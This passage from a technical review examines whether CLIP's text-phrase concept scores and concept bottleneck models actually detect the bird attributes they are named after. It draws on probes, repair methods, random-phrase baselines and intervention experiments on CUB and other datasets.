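Someone who wants to know whether a bird has a crest can't switch to a different concept that CLIP detects better. Suppose CLIP's scores are good detectors for 200 of 1,000 phrases, and a perfect filter keeps exactly those 200. A test of the filtered list gives an excellent result, but a user who picked one of the original 1,000 phrases in advance still has only a 20% chance that its score can be trusted. Filtering removes the other 800 phrases without making their scores any more accurate.

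This user can still try different wordings of the same concept, but needs labelled photographs to choose between them, and a small set can mislead. With ten crested and ten uncrested birds, the AUC of a useless phrase varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.13. The best of 20 useless phrases would then reach about 0.75 on average if their errors were independent. Similar wordings make similar errors, so the real figure would be lower, but the best phrase still needs to be tested on photographs that weren't used to choose it.

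## Whether the image features or the text phrases are at fault

Rewording a prompt changes the text embedding but not the image embedding. If "crested head pattern" fails and "a bird with a crest on its head" works, the image embedding contained something about the crest. If every wording fails, the crest may be missing from the image embedding or encoded in a direction that none of the phrases point to. If it is missing, developers need a different image encoder. Problems with the phrasing are much easier to fix because, as Koishigarina and colleagues point out, developers can keep the image embeddings they have already stored.

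### Training a probe on the same embedding

A linear probe can separate the two cases. It reads the same frozen image embedding as the concept score and computes

p_j(x) = σ(w_j · E_I(x) + b_j)

where σ is the sigmoid function. Training on labelled photographs chooses the direction w_j and the constant b_j. For image embeddings of length one, the concept score is also a dot product with a fixed direction, that of the phrase's text embedding. The phrase is therefore one of the directions that the probe could have chosen. (Debole and colleagues' fitted weights and constants are not a probe in this sense, because they only rescale the finished score.)

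Suppose an image embedding has just two numbers, one for how yellow the bird is overall and one for whether its throat is yellow. The similarity score for the phrase "a yellow throat" is the first number plus 0.2 times the second, while the probe uses only the second.

| Photograph | Overall yellow | Throat yellow | Phrase score | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow bird, yellow throat | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 |
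| Yellow bird, black throat | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Grey bird, yellow throat | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Grey bird, grey throat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The grey bird with the yellow throat scores lower on the phrase than the yellow bird with the black throat, so the phrase has an AUC of 0.75, while the probe has an AUC of 1. If the embedding lacked the second number, the two yellow birds would be identical, and so would the two grey ones. Every probe and phrase would then have an AUC of 0.5.

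If a linear probe clearly beats the phrase on new photographs, the phrase is at fault. If both fail, the embedding may lack the attribute or contain it in a form that a linear probe can't read, or the labels may be too few or too noisy. The photographs must be new because a probe with 512 weights can usually fit even random labels on a few hundred training examples.

### What probes have found so far

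The clearest result still comes from Koishigarina and colleagues' generated scenes, where probes recovered the colours that CLIP's scores mixed up. Most of the fault in those scenes lies in how the image and text embeddings align. This may not hold for birds, which have many more parts than those scenes had objects.

*Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Contrastive Models through Visual Representations* (2024) trained linear probes on frozen CLIP ViT-L/14 to recognise face attributes in real photographs from CelebA, and concluded that the image embeddings capture even subtle features. But the attributes correlate with gender, and the paper ranked them by an average that weights each group of faces by its size. A probe that partly relies on gender can score well on this average while failing on the smaller groups, such as men with an attribute that is more common among women.

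In Selvaraj and colleagues' 2024 experiment on real images of white blood cells, a predictor trained on human labels was much more accurate than the text scores of the pathology model PLIP. Their comparison models for birds and animals used a frozen image encoder. If the cell predictor did too, the encoder's features contained a lot of information that the text phrases failed to pick out. The comparison is rough, though, because the paper doesn't establish that both methods used exactly the same features.

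Phrases can also work well without any help. In *Text2Concept* (2023), Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues fitted a linear layer that translates the features of a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet into the embedding space of CLIP ViT-B/16. They scored RIVAL10 photographs against CLIP's text embeddings for 28 attributes, averaging each embedding over several templates. The AUC was 0.8, and 72% of the attributes reached at least 0.75. This result is much more favourable than Selvaraj and colleagues' on the same dataset, though the two studies differ in their measures, image features and number of attributes.

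On RIVAL10, however, a score for "wings" can do well just by separating trucks from birds. The result shows that text directions are good enough for coarse attributes across very different classes, but not that they can detect a yellow throat among 200 species of bird.

No published experiment appears to compare probes with text phrases for CUB's attributes on the same CLIP embeddings. The evidence for birds comes mainly from attempts to repair the scores.

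### Repairs that read more of the image

Selvaraj and colleagues kept CLIP's score and added a learned correction:

C_j(x) = E_I(x) · E_T(t_j) + LN(E*_I(x)) · w_j

Here E*_I(x) is the average of the features that the image encoder computes for the separate patches of the picture, and LN rescales that average to a standard range. Training adjusts the weights w_j together with the final classifier, using three losses:

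- The concept loss compares the scores with human labels, where a photograph has them.
- The classification loss rewards naming the right species.
- The contrastive loss makes the concept scores of two photographs of one species similar, and those of different species dissimilar.

On CUB, concept accuracy rose from 24.43% to 63.53% with nine labelled examples per species (about 30% of the concept labels). On AwA2, it rose from 49.02% to 81.13% with ten labelled examples per class (1.4% of the labels). These gains show that the image encoder computes features that are useful for predicting the attributes.

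They don't show that the phrases were at fault. If the correction had read the original embedding, the formula would have become

C_j(x) = E_I(x) · (E_T(t_j) + w_j)

and the repair would have amounted to replacing the phrase's direction with a better one. But the correction reads 768 numbers averaged over the patches, while the original score uses a 512-number embedding that the encoder produces by another route. The throat's colour could survive in the patch average and be missing from the final embedding, in which case no rewording of the phrase would recover it.

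The contrastive loss also treats a photograph of a black male Red-winged Blackbird and one of a streaked female as a matching pair, so training pushes their concept scores together. After training, the average spread of the scores within a species was 0.08, compared with 0.19 for CLIP. This comparison is rough because the two models' scales differ. Some of the lost spread was surely noise, but the loss cannot distinguish noise from a real difference between two birds.

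CoAt-CBM, which Zhong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-wise Attention for Fine-grained Concept Bottleneck Models*, built on CLIP ViT-L/14, gives every concept its own way of reading the picture. Each concept i has a learned vector, called a query, which assigns a weight α_ip to each patch p and to the global image feature. The model multiplies the features z_p by a learned matrix W_V, adds them up with these weights, and takes the cosine between the result and CLIP's text embedding of the phrase, t_i. Apart from the normalisation of length, the score is

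s_i = Σ_p α_ip z_p · (W_V t_i)

In principle, the query for "yellow throat" can attend mainly to the throat. But W_V also changes the direction that represents the phrase among the image features, from t_i to W_V t_i. An improvement could come from attending to better patches or from using a better direction, so this design doesn't isolate the text side either.

A contrastive loss trains the scores. If P is the set of concepts associated with the photograph's class, and τ is a temperature, the loss is

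L = −log [Σ_(i in P) exp(s_i/τ) / Σ_(all i) exp(s_i/τ)]

It falls when the concepts listed for the class score higher than all the others. To measure concept quality, Zhong and colleagues took the top-scoring concepts for each photograph, as many as are listed for its class, and asked GPT-4o, a multimodal language model, which were relevant to the picture. The results for CUB, in percent, were as follows.

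| Model | Class accuracy | Top concepts judged relevant |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62.21 | 36.10 |
| LaBo | 81.96 | 58.77 |
| CoAt-CBM without the contrastive loss | 88.47 | 37.61 |
| CoAt-CBM with a separate yes-or-no loss per concept | 86.80 | 65.29 |
| CoAt-CBM | 89.13 | 72.49 |

Reading the patches with one query per concept hardly improves the concepts by itself. Without the contrastive loss, the share of relevant concepts is within two points of CLIP's, except on CIFAR-10, where it is 9.88% compared with CLIP's 37.98%. Nearly all of the improvement on birds depends on training the model with information about which concepts belong to which class.

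Those lists are the same for every photograph of a species, so the model can reduce the loss by recognising the species and raising the scores of everything on its list. The measured quality would then be the share of a typical species list that GPT-4o accepts for a typical photograph, and 72.49% is a plausible value for that share. GPT-4o may also recognise the species, and so accept a concept that is relevant to an Acadian Flycatcher but not visible in the picture.

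### Reweighting the score without changing the phrase

*Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* takes a more revealing approach for this question, because it leaves the phrase embedding and the encoder's weights untouched. Kazmierczak and colleagues call the method CHILI. Inside CLIP's image encoder, many units called attention heads, arranged in layers, each gather information from the patches. The final score is approximately a sum of small contributions, one for each layer l, head h and patch i:

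s(x, t) = Σ_l Σ_h Σ_i A_(i,l,h)(t) + ε

where ε collects the parts that don't come from attention heads. For each head, the contributions form a coarse map of the picture.

The researchers smooth each map to remove isolated extreme values, which tend to carry information about the whole picture instead of their own location. Then they compare the maps with outlines of the concepts in training photographs. The more a head's high values tend to overlap with the outlines, the closer its weight w_(l,h) gets to 1. CHILI treats the smoothed map times w_(l,h) as the object part of the score and the map times 1 − w_(l,h) as context, and keeps only the object part.

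Its AUC for telling photographs that show a concept from photographs of the same class that don't is higher than CLIP's on all three datasets:

| Dataset | Full CLIP score | Object part only |
|---|---|---|
| MonumAI | 0.550 | 0.587 |
| ImageNet | 0.495 | 0.596 |
| CUB | 0.485 | 0.533 |

Class accuracy fell only slightly. Since the phrase stayed the same, the gain must come from the image features. At least on ImageNet, some evidence from the right place already pointed in the phrase's direction, but contributions from elsewhere outweighed it.

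An AUC of 0.533 is still close to guessing, and LTC, an earlier correction method, scored almost the same on CUB (0.532). Kazmierczak and colleagues acknowledge that their split ignores the effects of earlier layers on later ones. Each head also has a single weight for all concepts, so the method can't use one set of heads for tails and another for throats. The remaining errors on CUB could come from this crude split, from the phrases, or from the encoder's failure to capture some attributes.

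### Does a map on the bird test the colour?

In *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026) learn new concept directions without attribute labels. Their method, EZPC, stores the text embeddings of the concept phrases as the columns of a matrix Φ and initializes a learned matrix A to Φ. The concept values of an image x are E_I(x)A. Training adjusts A using one loss that keeps it close to Φ and another that makes class predictions computed from the concept values agree with CLIP's.

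The learned directions stay related to the phrases, with an average cosine of 0.65 on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Training has to move them away from the original phrase embeddings because those are too similar to one another, with an average cosine of 0.69 between pairs. Their shared component dominates the calculation, and when the method used the original embeddings as its directions (A = Φ), it classified only 1.3% of the images from its training classes correctly. Training raised this to 67.4%. This fault is on the text side, but it concerns how well the phrases work together as a set of coordinates. A single phrase can still rank photographs correctly even if its embedding shares a large component with the others.

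To find out which part of a photograph a concept value comes from, Ozdemir and colleagues divided each photograph into a 7 by 7 grid of patches and computed the value for every patch. They report measurements for one species, the Indigo Bunting. The patch with the highest value lay on the bird in 96.7% of the photographs for "a blue-gray body" and in 1.7% for "a red face". With about 60 photographs, that would be 58 photographs for the first phrase and 1 for the second.

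The check used an outline of the whole bird. A male Indigo Bunting is blue almost all over, so a map that responds to anything bird-like would pass as easily as one that responds to blue-grey plumage. The measure also doesn't count activation outside the outline. On average, only about half of the total activation for "a blue-gray body" was on the bird.

The comparison with "a red face" doesn't isolate colour, because the phrase changes the body part as well. Its 1.7% is also suspiciously low. If the bird fills a fifth of the picture, a patch chosen at random would hit it 20% of the time. The likely reason is that the procedure sets negative values to zero, and the maps for "a red face" were nearly zero everywhere. In an all-zero map, the "highest" patch is arbitrary, and many programs return the first one, in the top left corner. The 1.7% therefore mostly reflects that "a red face" scored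 low compared with other concepts, as it would if CLIP had recognised the species.

Two small changes would make this a test of colour. If the score tracks colour, "a red body" should score low on the same blue males, even though the body is in the same place, and "a blue-gray body" should score lower on the brown females than on the males. If "a blue-gray body" scores just as high on the females, the score tracks the species rather than the colour.

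EZPC is unlikely to correct such an error, because its training rewards agreement with CLIP. Ozdemir and colleagues found that some top concepts reflect the class rather than the picture, such as "a hammock" for photographs of the sea. Others made no sense, such as "a pack of dholes" (Asian wild dogs) for a Cardinal.

### How a probe can look up the answer

A good probe result on CUB wouldn't settle the matter if the probe had learned from class-level labels. Let μ_c be the average image embedding of species c, and let a_cj be 1 if the species is labelled as having attribute j and 0 otherwise. A probe that only looks up the species needs a direction with

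w_j · μ_c + b_j = a_cj for every species c

That gives 200 equations, and a probe on a 512-number embedding has 513 adjustable values. If the 200 averages are linearly independent, an exact solution exists for *any* list of zeros and ones, even one made by tossing a coin for each species. The match would be imperfect on individual photographs, but species are easy to identify from CLIP's image features. In Selvaraj and colleagues' experiments, a classifier trained on frozen ViT-B/16 features identified 79.21% of CUB's birds correctly.

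The coin toss would make a useful control. If a probe detects the invented attribute about as well as "yellow throat" on new photographs of the same species, its success with "yellow throat" is not evidence that it detects yellow throats. Image-level labels weaken the shortcut but don't remove it, because most birds of a species look alike.

A probe for the invented attribute should fall to an AUC of 0.5 on species it never saw in training, while a real detector should keep working. Ozdemir and colleagues held out a fifth of CUB's species, but they measured class accuracy on them rather than concept accuracy. In Zang and colleagues' study, people judged the concepts on held-out species to be better after fine-tuning. Testing on held-out species is still imperfect, because a probe may guess a new warbler's throat colour from its resemblance to other warblers.

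Comparing photographs within one species closes that gap. Of the repairs described here, only CHILI has been tested this way. The test is difficult with natural photographs because most species vary little and the labels for individual birds are noisy.

*SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using generated images of birds that don't exist, such as a Blue Jay with a yellow crown. When prompted for such a bird, an image generator tends to produce an ordinary Blue Jay, so the researchers generated two pictures at once from the same random noise, one of the altered jay and one of some bird with a yellow crown. Early in the process, they averaged the two wherever the generator's predictions were similar, then gradually let them separate, and kept only the picture of the jay. Another model and human reviewers filtered the results, leaving 38,400 images that cover 33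 species and 32 substituted attributes.

In this test, a model that infers attributes from the species gets the wrong answer. The concept bottleneck models that Bader and colleagues examined scored up to 96.7% on CUB's attributes but at most 45.7% on the substituted ones. For the Blue Jay with the yellow crown, one model returned exactly the attributes of a normal Blue Jay. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because a model that always answers "absent" is about 90% accurate on CUB but would miss every substituted attribute. The generated images may also cause some errors. Still, models trained on image-level labels also failed, which suggests that better labels alone don't stop models from relying on the species.

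Bader and colleagues report that leading vision-language models also failed to detect the substitutions reliably. Because they tested complete scores, their result doesn't show whether the image features or the text phrases are at fault. To find out for CLIP, someone could train a probe for "yellow crown" on real photographs with image-level labels, then apply both the probe and the phrase to the same image embeddings of the altered jays. If the probe detected the yellow crowns and the phrase didn't, the phrase would be at fault. No such test appears to have been published.

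## Why accurate classification does not validate the concept names

Selvaraj and colleagues' results show that classifiers built on CLIP's concept scores can identify bird species accurately. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) argue in *VLG-CBM* that such accuracy is not reliable evidence that the scores roughly match the phrases they are named after. They say concept bottleneck models are usually judged by their accuracy on the assumption that a model confusing red wings with black ones should also confuse species.

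A concept score can be consistently wrong without reducing classification accuracy. If every Vermilion Flycatcher scores high for "a red coloured wing", the score helps to identify flycatchers even though their wings are black. Baron and colleagues' tests suggest that CLIP can also recognise a species without detecting its attributes. Debole and colleagues' label-free model classified birds well despite its poor agreement with the attribute labels.

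### The phrases as a change of basis

Let v be an image embedding of d numbers, and let T be a matrix whose k rows are the text embeddings of the k phrases. If all embeddings have length one, the concept scores are

s = Tv

The linear classifier multiplies these scores by a matrix W, which has one row of weights per class. Leaving out the constants, its logits are

Ws = WTv

The product WT is a single matrix that acts directly on the image embedding, just like the weight matrix U of an ordinary linear classifier without concepts. Suppose that T has *full column rank*, meaning that d of the phrases have linearly independent embeddings. T then has a pseudoinverse T⁺ with T⁺T = I, the identity matrix. Setting W = UT⁺ gives

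WTv = UT⁺Tv = Uv

The concept classifier therefore makes the same predictions as U on every image. The proof requires the phrases' embeddings to point in enough different directions, but it does not depend on what the phrases mean.

For example, suppose that an embedding has two numbers, v₁ and v₂, and that v₁ is high only for Vermilion Flycatchers. The phrases "a tax return" and "a ferry timetable" have the embeddings (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), so their scores are

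s₁ = 0.8v₁ + 0.6v₂ and s₂ = 0.6v₁ + 0.8v₂

A classifier with the weights 2.86 and −2.14 then computes

2.86s₁ − 2.14s₂ ≈ v₁

The classifier identifies flycatchers as well as the original embedding does, even though it lists the tax return as evidence for the species. Replacing its phrases with two about wings that had the same embeddings would leave its predictions unchanged.

The equivalence requires weights that can take any value. LaBo couldn't use the −2.14 because its weights are positive. Training may also fail to find the exact solution, especially when it penalises large weights, because separating similar phrases requires large weights of opposite sign. The algebra shows that high accuracy can't rule out that a classifier ignores the meaning of its phrases, though it doesn't prove that a particular classifier does.

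### Fewer phrases than dimensions

CUB has 312 attributes and many CLIP embeddings have 512 dimensions, so T can't have full column rank for those embeddings. Each row of WT is a weighted sum of text embeddings, so the classifier can use at most 312 of the 512 dimensions and ignores whatever the image embedding contains in the rest. It can still reproduce U exactly if every row of U lies in the space spanned by the text embeddings, but nothing guarantees this.

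Srivastava and colleagues calculated the expected loss when random numbers replace the text embeddings. If w is the weight vector for one class, a random k-dimensional space contains on average a share k/d of its squared length. The expected squared error in that class's logit is then at most

λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖²

where λ_max is the variance of the image embeddings in the direction in which they vary most. With k = 312 and d = 512, the factor 1 − k/d is 0.39, and it reaches zero when k = d. The real error may be much smaller, because the bound treats every direction as if it varied as much as the most variable one. Text embeddings aren't random either, so only an experiment can show how much accuracy a set of phrases loses.

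Yun and colleagues tested CLIP ViT-B/32 on MIT-States, where the task is to name an attribute and an object, such as "ripe apple". They used 360 concept prompts, for 115 attributes and 245 objects, and compared the resulting scores with the raw 512-number image embedding. They also tried replacing the text embeddings with either a matrix of random numbers or a matrix trained for the task.

| Input to the linear model | Test AUC | Best accuracy, pairs seen in training | Best accuracy, new pairs |
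|---|---|---|---|
| Concept scores | 6.9 | 34.0 | 27.9 |
| Raw image embedding | 7.0 | 36.1 | 26.4 |
| Random projection | 6.2 | 34.5 | 25.1 |
| Learned projection | 6.2 | 34.5 | 24.9 |

Yun and colleagues compute this AUC by varying a constant that they add to the scores of all pairs absent from training. As the constant grows, accuracy on these pairs tends to rise and accuracy on seen pairs tends to fall. The AUC is the area under the curve of one accuracy against the other, so it doesn't measure concept detection, and 6.9% isn't worse than guessing. The best earlier method in their comparison reached 5.1%.

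The random projection achieves 90% of the concept scores' AUC. Yun and colleagues conclude that the scores are useful mainly because of CLIP's image encoder. But the phrases seem to help a little, since the concept scores have the highest accuracy on new pairs, higher even than the raw embedding. Directions for "ripe" and "apple" may make it easier to recognise combinations that the training images didn't include.

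### Bottlenecks made of random words

In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested meaningless phrases of one to five words drawn at random from the English vocabulary. They trained a linear classifier on the phrases' CLIP ViT-B/32 scores. Unlike Roth and colleagues' random descriptors, these phrases had no class name beside them. The table shows the percent accuracy with these phrases and with attributes written by GPT-3. All classes share the same 4 or 512 phrases.

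| Dataset | 4 random | 4 from GPT-3 | 512 random | 512 from GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 2.42 | 12.98 | 64.79 | 67.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | 31.26 | 60.30 | 92.81 | 93.67 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10.17 | 16.13 | 77.40 | 77.55 |
| Stanford Cars | 5.06 | 13.41 | 75.09 | 75.13 |
| ImageNet animals | 3.78 | 8.81 | 75.12 | 75.75 |

With 512 phrases, meaningful phrases are at most three percentage points more accurate than random ones, and on cars the difference is 0.04 points. With only four phrases, the meaningful ones are more than five times as accurate on CUB. Yan and colleagues found that 256 random phrases did nearly as well as 512 on CUB, but accuracy dropped sharply at 64.

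They suggest that random phrases work because their embeddings are nearly orthogonal, but the algebra doesn't require this, since similar vectors can still be linearly independent. In the flycatcher example, the embeddings of the two phrases have a cosine of 0.96, and the bottleneck loses no information. Ozdemir and colleagues found that CLIP's embeddings of different phrases are often quite similar.

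Yan and colleagues also tried phrases made of one to three random colours and the word "wings". These phrases did better than random words when there were few of them but worse when there were many, presumably because they cover fewer directions. The meaning of the phrases evidently matters more when the classifier has few scores.

Another comparison by Yan and colleagues shows why species accuracy is hard to interpret. Using all 312 CUB attributes, a classifier trained on CLIP's scores identified the species correctly 52.60% of the time, while one trained on the human yes-or-no labels did so 47.38% of the time. With eight attributes, the figures were 12.64% and 4.02%. They attribute the difference to noise in the human labels, which is plausible for image-level labels. But CLIP's scores could also produce higher accuracy because they contain information about the species beyond the named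 attributes, and species accuracy alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Limiting the number of concepts per class

A possible reply is that accuracy becomes informative again if the bottleneck is small enough. Srivastava and colleagues propose to compare models at the same *number of effective concepts* (NEC), which is the average number of nonzero weights per class:

NEC = (1/C) Σ_k Σ_j 1[w_kj ≠ 0]

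Here C is the number of classes, and the bracket is 1 for each nonzero weight and 0 otherwise. To reach a given NEC, they train with a penalty that pushes weights to zero, then remove the smallest remaining weights. For their random baseline, they fill the concept layer with random numbers and never train it, so its values don't correspond to any phrases.

The table shows class accuracy on CUB in percent. The averages cover six limits from 5 to 30 concepts per class. One image encoder is CLIP's ResNet-50, and the other is a ResNet-18 already trained to recognise CUB's species.

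| Concept layer | CLIP encoder, NEC 5 | CLIP encoder, average | CUB-trained encoder, NEC 5 | CUB-trained encoder, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 25.37 | 40.13 | 68.91 | 73.44 |
| Label-free | 31.35 | 52.70 | 53.51 | 69.11 |
| LaBo | 41.97 | 59.27 | – | – |
| VLG-CBM | 60.38 | 66.03 | 75.79 | 75.82 |

The results with the CLIP encoder partly support the reply. At five concepts per class, the random layer's accuracy is 35 points lower than that of VLG-CBM, which learns its concepts from an object detector. But the random layer identifies a quarter of the birds correctly, compared with one in 200 for guessing.

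The reply largely fails with the CUB-trained encoder. The random layer reaches 68.91% accuracy at five concepts per class, only 7 points behind VLG-CBM and 15 points ahead of the label-free model, even though the label-free model's concepts have readable names and the random layer's have no meaning.

A limit on the number of concepts can apply to the whole classifier or to each class separately. Yan and colleagues' four phrases serve all 200 species, so the classifier receives only four numbers per photograph. A limit of five per class leaves all 512 values of the random layer available, and each species can use a different five, from about 290 billion possible combinations. If the encoder has already separated the species, training can find random values that separate them too. When Srivastava and colleagues restricted Yan and colleagues' method to five phrases in total, its accuracy with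 the CLIP encoder fell to 3.63%, so results for "five concepts" can depend heavily on whether the limit is total or per class.

### Accuracy follows the image encoder

Tapli and colleagues show that the same problem affects models trained to reproduce concept scores. In the label-free model, one matrix turns the image features into concept values, and a second turns those values into logits. The two matrices again multiply into one. They trained such models on ResNet-50 features, with target scores from SAIL, another image-text model. The models reached over 85% accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, whether the concepts were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law, compared with 91.30% for a linear probe on the image features. There were 2,500 random strings and only 2,048 image features, so turning the features into concept values need not lose any dimensions.

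Putting a non-linear step inside the concept layer prevents the matrices from merging. With this step, irrelevant concepts lowered accuracy by roughly 25 points on the same images, so accuracy became more sensitive to the choice of concepts. But a model that scores about 85% with relevant concepts would still score about 60% with irrelevant ones, compared with 1% for guessing. The change also doesn't help classifiers that use CLIP's scores directly, because those scores are linear in the image embedding.

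Tapli and colleagues also varied the image encoder and the model that supplied the target scores. With CLIP supplying the scores, accuracy rose from 89.16% with ResNet-50 to 95.84% with Perception Encoder, a newer image encoder. With Perception Encoder fixed, four sources of scores gave between 93.56% and 96.14%. Linear probes on the two encoders reached 91.30% and 96.56%, so accuracy mostly followed the quality of the image features, partly because training also rewarded the concept models for matching the probe. Still, class accuracy would be a poor way to choose the source with the most accurate concept scores.

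Yan and colleagues' results can be interpreted the same way. With 32 phrases, accuracy on CUB rose from 56.11% with CLIP's ResNet-50 to 82.60% with a much larger OpenCLIP model (ViT-H/14). They believe the stronger model estimates the attributes more accurately. That may be true, but an embedding that separates the species better could produce the same improvement without detecting throats or wings any better.

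Tapli and colleagues measure how strongly a few concepts stand out in each image, a check that doesn't depend on accuracy. They convert each image's 100 highest scores to probabilities with a softmax and compute the entropy, which is lower when fewer concepts dominate. For CLIP on CUB, the entropy is 4.456 for the bird attributes and 4.422 for the Roman law terms, so the measure slightly favors Roman law. SAIL gives the expected order, with 4.305 for the attributes and 4.491 for Roman law. A bird has many attributes at once, so low entropy may not indicate that the concepts fit the image. Either way, the measure can't confirm that CLIP's bird scores match their names.

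### What a sparse classifier can still get wrong

Good accuracy with few phrases does provide some evidence about the scores. When Yan and colleagues asked GPT-3 for useful visual features of each bird and selected eight phrases from the answers, accuracy was 31.67%. When they asked for useless features, it was 19.64%. If a small bottleneck does much better than a random one of the same size on the same encoder, its scores must be better at separating the classes. But this doesn't show that each score detects the property it is named after, only that the scores as a group help separate the classes.

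A model could have 200 concept scores, with names such as "red wing" and "yellow throat", that are each high for exactly one species. It could then classify every species perfectly with one nonzero weight per class, giving an NEC of 1. Yet each score could stay the same when the wing or throat is hidden, and "yellow throat" would be low for every other yellow-throated species. A strict limit on NEC even favours such scores, because a true detector for yellow throats responds to many species and does less to single out any one of them.

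VLG-CBM's training labels encourage this kind of shortcut. For each training photograph, Grounding DINO searches only for phrases that a language model has listed for the bird's species. If "blue head" is listed for just one species, photographs of other species can never be labelled positive for it, even if the bird has a blue head. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) identifies these class-dependent labels as a remaining source of leakage.

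Inaccurate concept labels may not reduce class accuracy much. Srivastava and colleagues compared Grounding DINO's detections with CUB's attribute labels and found a mean precision of 0.72 at the threshold they used for training. VLG-CBM still reached 75.79% accuracy with five concepts per class, less than one percentage point below the ordinary network's 76.70%.

Researchers can also choose directions before naming them. Yan and colleagues first train a small set of vectors to separate the classes, while keeping them close to the text embeddings as a group. They then replace each vector with the nearest unused GPT-3 phrase. One of the 32 phrases selected for CUB is "Broad tail that is shorter than other pelican species". It was selected because its embedding was close to a useful vector. Its score may help separate the 200 species, but the method includes no test of whether the score depends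 on the tail.

Srivastava and colleagues found that other models still produced wrong or unhelpful explanations when limited to five concepts per class. For one photograph, the concept that contributed most in the restricted LaBo model was "closely related to the goldfinch". The score for this phrase may identify goldfinches very well, but the phrase doesn't name a visible property that the score could detect.

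## Reading the classifier's weights as concept importance

Let r be the redness of a bird's wings and g the greenness of the background, each either 0 or 1. Suppose that the score named "red wing" mostly follows the background and the score named "green belly" follows only the background:

s₁ = 0.2r + 0.8g and s₂ = g

A classifier for a red-winged species gives these scores the weights 5 and −4. It then computes

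5s₁ − 4s₂ = r + 4g − 4g = r

This is exactly the redness of the wing, so the classifier never makes a mistake. The table shows its explanations for four equally common kinds of photograph. Each contribution is the weight times the score's difference from its average, which is 0.5 for both scores.

| Photograph | "red wing" score | "green belly" score | Contribution of "red wing" | Contribution of "green belly" | Total |
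|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red wing, green background | 1.0 | 1 | +2.5 | −2.0 | +0.5 |
| Red wing, grey background | 0.2 | 0 | −1.5 | +2.0 | +0.5 |
| Black wing, green background | 0.8 | 1 | +1.5 | −2.0 | −0.5 |
| Black wing, grey background | 0 | 0 | −2.5 | +2.0 | −0.5 |

In the second row, the classifier correctly identifies a red-winged bird. But according to the contributions, the bird's wing counts against the species and its lack of a green belly is the main reason for the prediction, even though neither score depends on the belly.

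### Replacing the scores with true attributes

In 2022, Yun and colleagues tested whether classifiers trained on real CLIP scores have this problem. They reasoned that if the scores detect the concepts they are named after, a classifier trained on them should learn nearly the same rule as one trained on the true attributes. It should then still work when given the true attributes as input.

They trained one linear classifier on CUB's class-level labels and another on the scores of CLIP ViT-B/32, then gave the labels to both. Their measure of interpretability is the gap in accuracy, where a smaller gap is better:

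Δ = accuracy of the label-trained classifier − accuracy of the score-trained classifier

In this *full intervention*, the labels replace every score. Yun and colleagues also tried a *partial intervention*, which sets the scores for the species' attributes to 1 and leaves the others unchanged. They ran the same tests on ViLT and ALBEF, two image-text models that combine the picture and the text inside the network. The table shows how often each classifier named the right species, in percent.

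| Source of the scores | Its own scores | Full intervention | Partial intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 52.6 | 8.0 | 32.9 |
| ViLT | 40.1 | 9.2 | 19.3 |
| ALBEF | 44.6 | 7.6 | 30.2 |

The label-trained classifier reached 98.0%, 90 points above the CLIP-based one. Giving the CLIP-based classifier correct information about the bird made it much worse at naming the species. It was still more accurate than guessing, which would be right 0.5% of the time, so its weights have some connection with the attributes.

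More training data didn't strengthen that connection. With five training photographs per species, the CLIP classifier was right 33.2% of the time on its own scores and 7.8% of the time after full intervention. Training on all the photographs raised accuracy on its own scores by 19 points and accuracy after full intervention by 0.2 points.

Full intervention had the opposite effect on MIT-States, raising the AUC for seen and unseen pairs from 6.9 to 30.0, compared with 99.9 for the label-trained classifier. Yun and colleagues attribute the contrast to complexity, since a pair involves two concepts and a bird involves many. Even so, 30.0 is a poor result, because the true concepts for "ripe apple" are "ripe" and "apple", so intervention on MIT-States supplies the whole answer.

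### The concepts with the largest weights

For a species with k true attributes, Yun and colleagues also counted how many of the k concepts with the largest weights were among the true ones. The share was 96.5% for the label-trained classifier and 37.6% for the one trained on CLIP's scores. Picking concepts at random would give roughly 10%, if about one label in ten is positive.

The CLIP classifier did not get the complete list right for any species, while the label-trained one did for 97.0%. The criterion is very strict, so a score of zero makes the CLIP classifier look worse than it is. If a species has 28 attributes and each top weight has an independent 90% chance of being right, the complete list would be right only about 5% of the time.

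On MIT-States, 68.5% of the CLIP classifier's top object concepts were correct, but only 34.3% of its top attribute concepts were. This fits the earlier evidence that CLIP recognises objects more reliably than their attributes.

On CUB, the weights matched the true colours more often for the nape (56.4%) than for the wing (41.7%), so the match wasn't always better for larger body parts.

The weights depend on the prompt more than accuracy does. Yun and colleagues repeated the MIT-States experiment with seven templates, including "a bad photo of the …" and "art of the …". The AUC on CLIP's own scores averaged 7.1, with a standard deviation of 0.2. After full intervention it averaged 39.9, with a standard deviation of 3.0, so the relative spread was almost three times as large. The template in their main experiment had given only 30.0. A developer who compared templates by accuracy alone would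 miss considerable differences in the classifiers' weights.

Averaging the text embeddings of seven templates raised the AUC after intervention from 40.9 to 47.7, but with CLIP's own scores it rose only from 7.1 to 7.2. Neither comparison tests the expert wording that Zang and colleagues criticise in the bird attributes.

### How much of the collapse is a matter of scale

The labels are 0 or 1, whereas CLIP's cosines for a phrase usually lie close together. This change of scale can make an intervention fail even if every score detects its concept perfectly.

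Suppose a score is always 0.26 when its concept is present and 0.22 when it is absent. A classifier for a species with both a crest and a red wing adds the scores for those two concepts, multiplies the sum by 100, subtracts 50, and outputs "yes" if the result is positive.

| Bird | Result with the scores | Result with 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Crest and red wing | 2 | 150 |
| Crest only | −2 | 50 |
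| Neither | −6 | −50 |

The classifier is always right when it uses the scores. After the intervention, it accepts a bird that has only a crest, even though the detectors are perfect and the weights are sensible.

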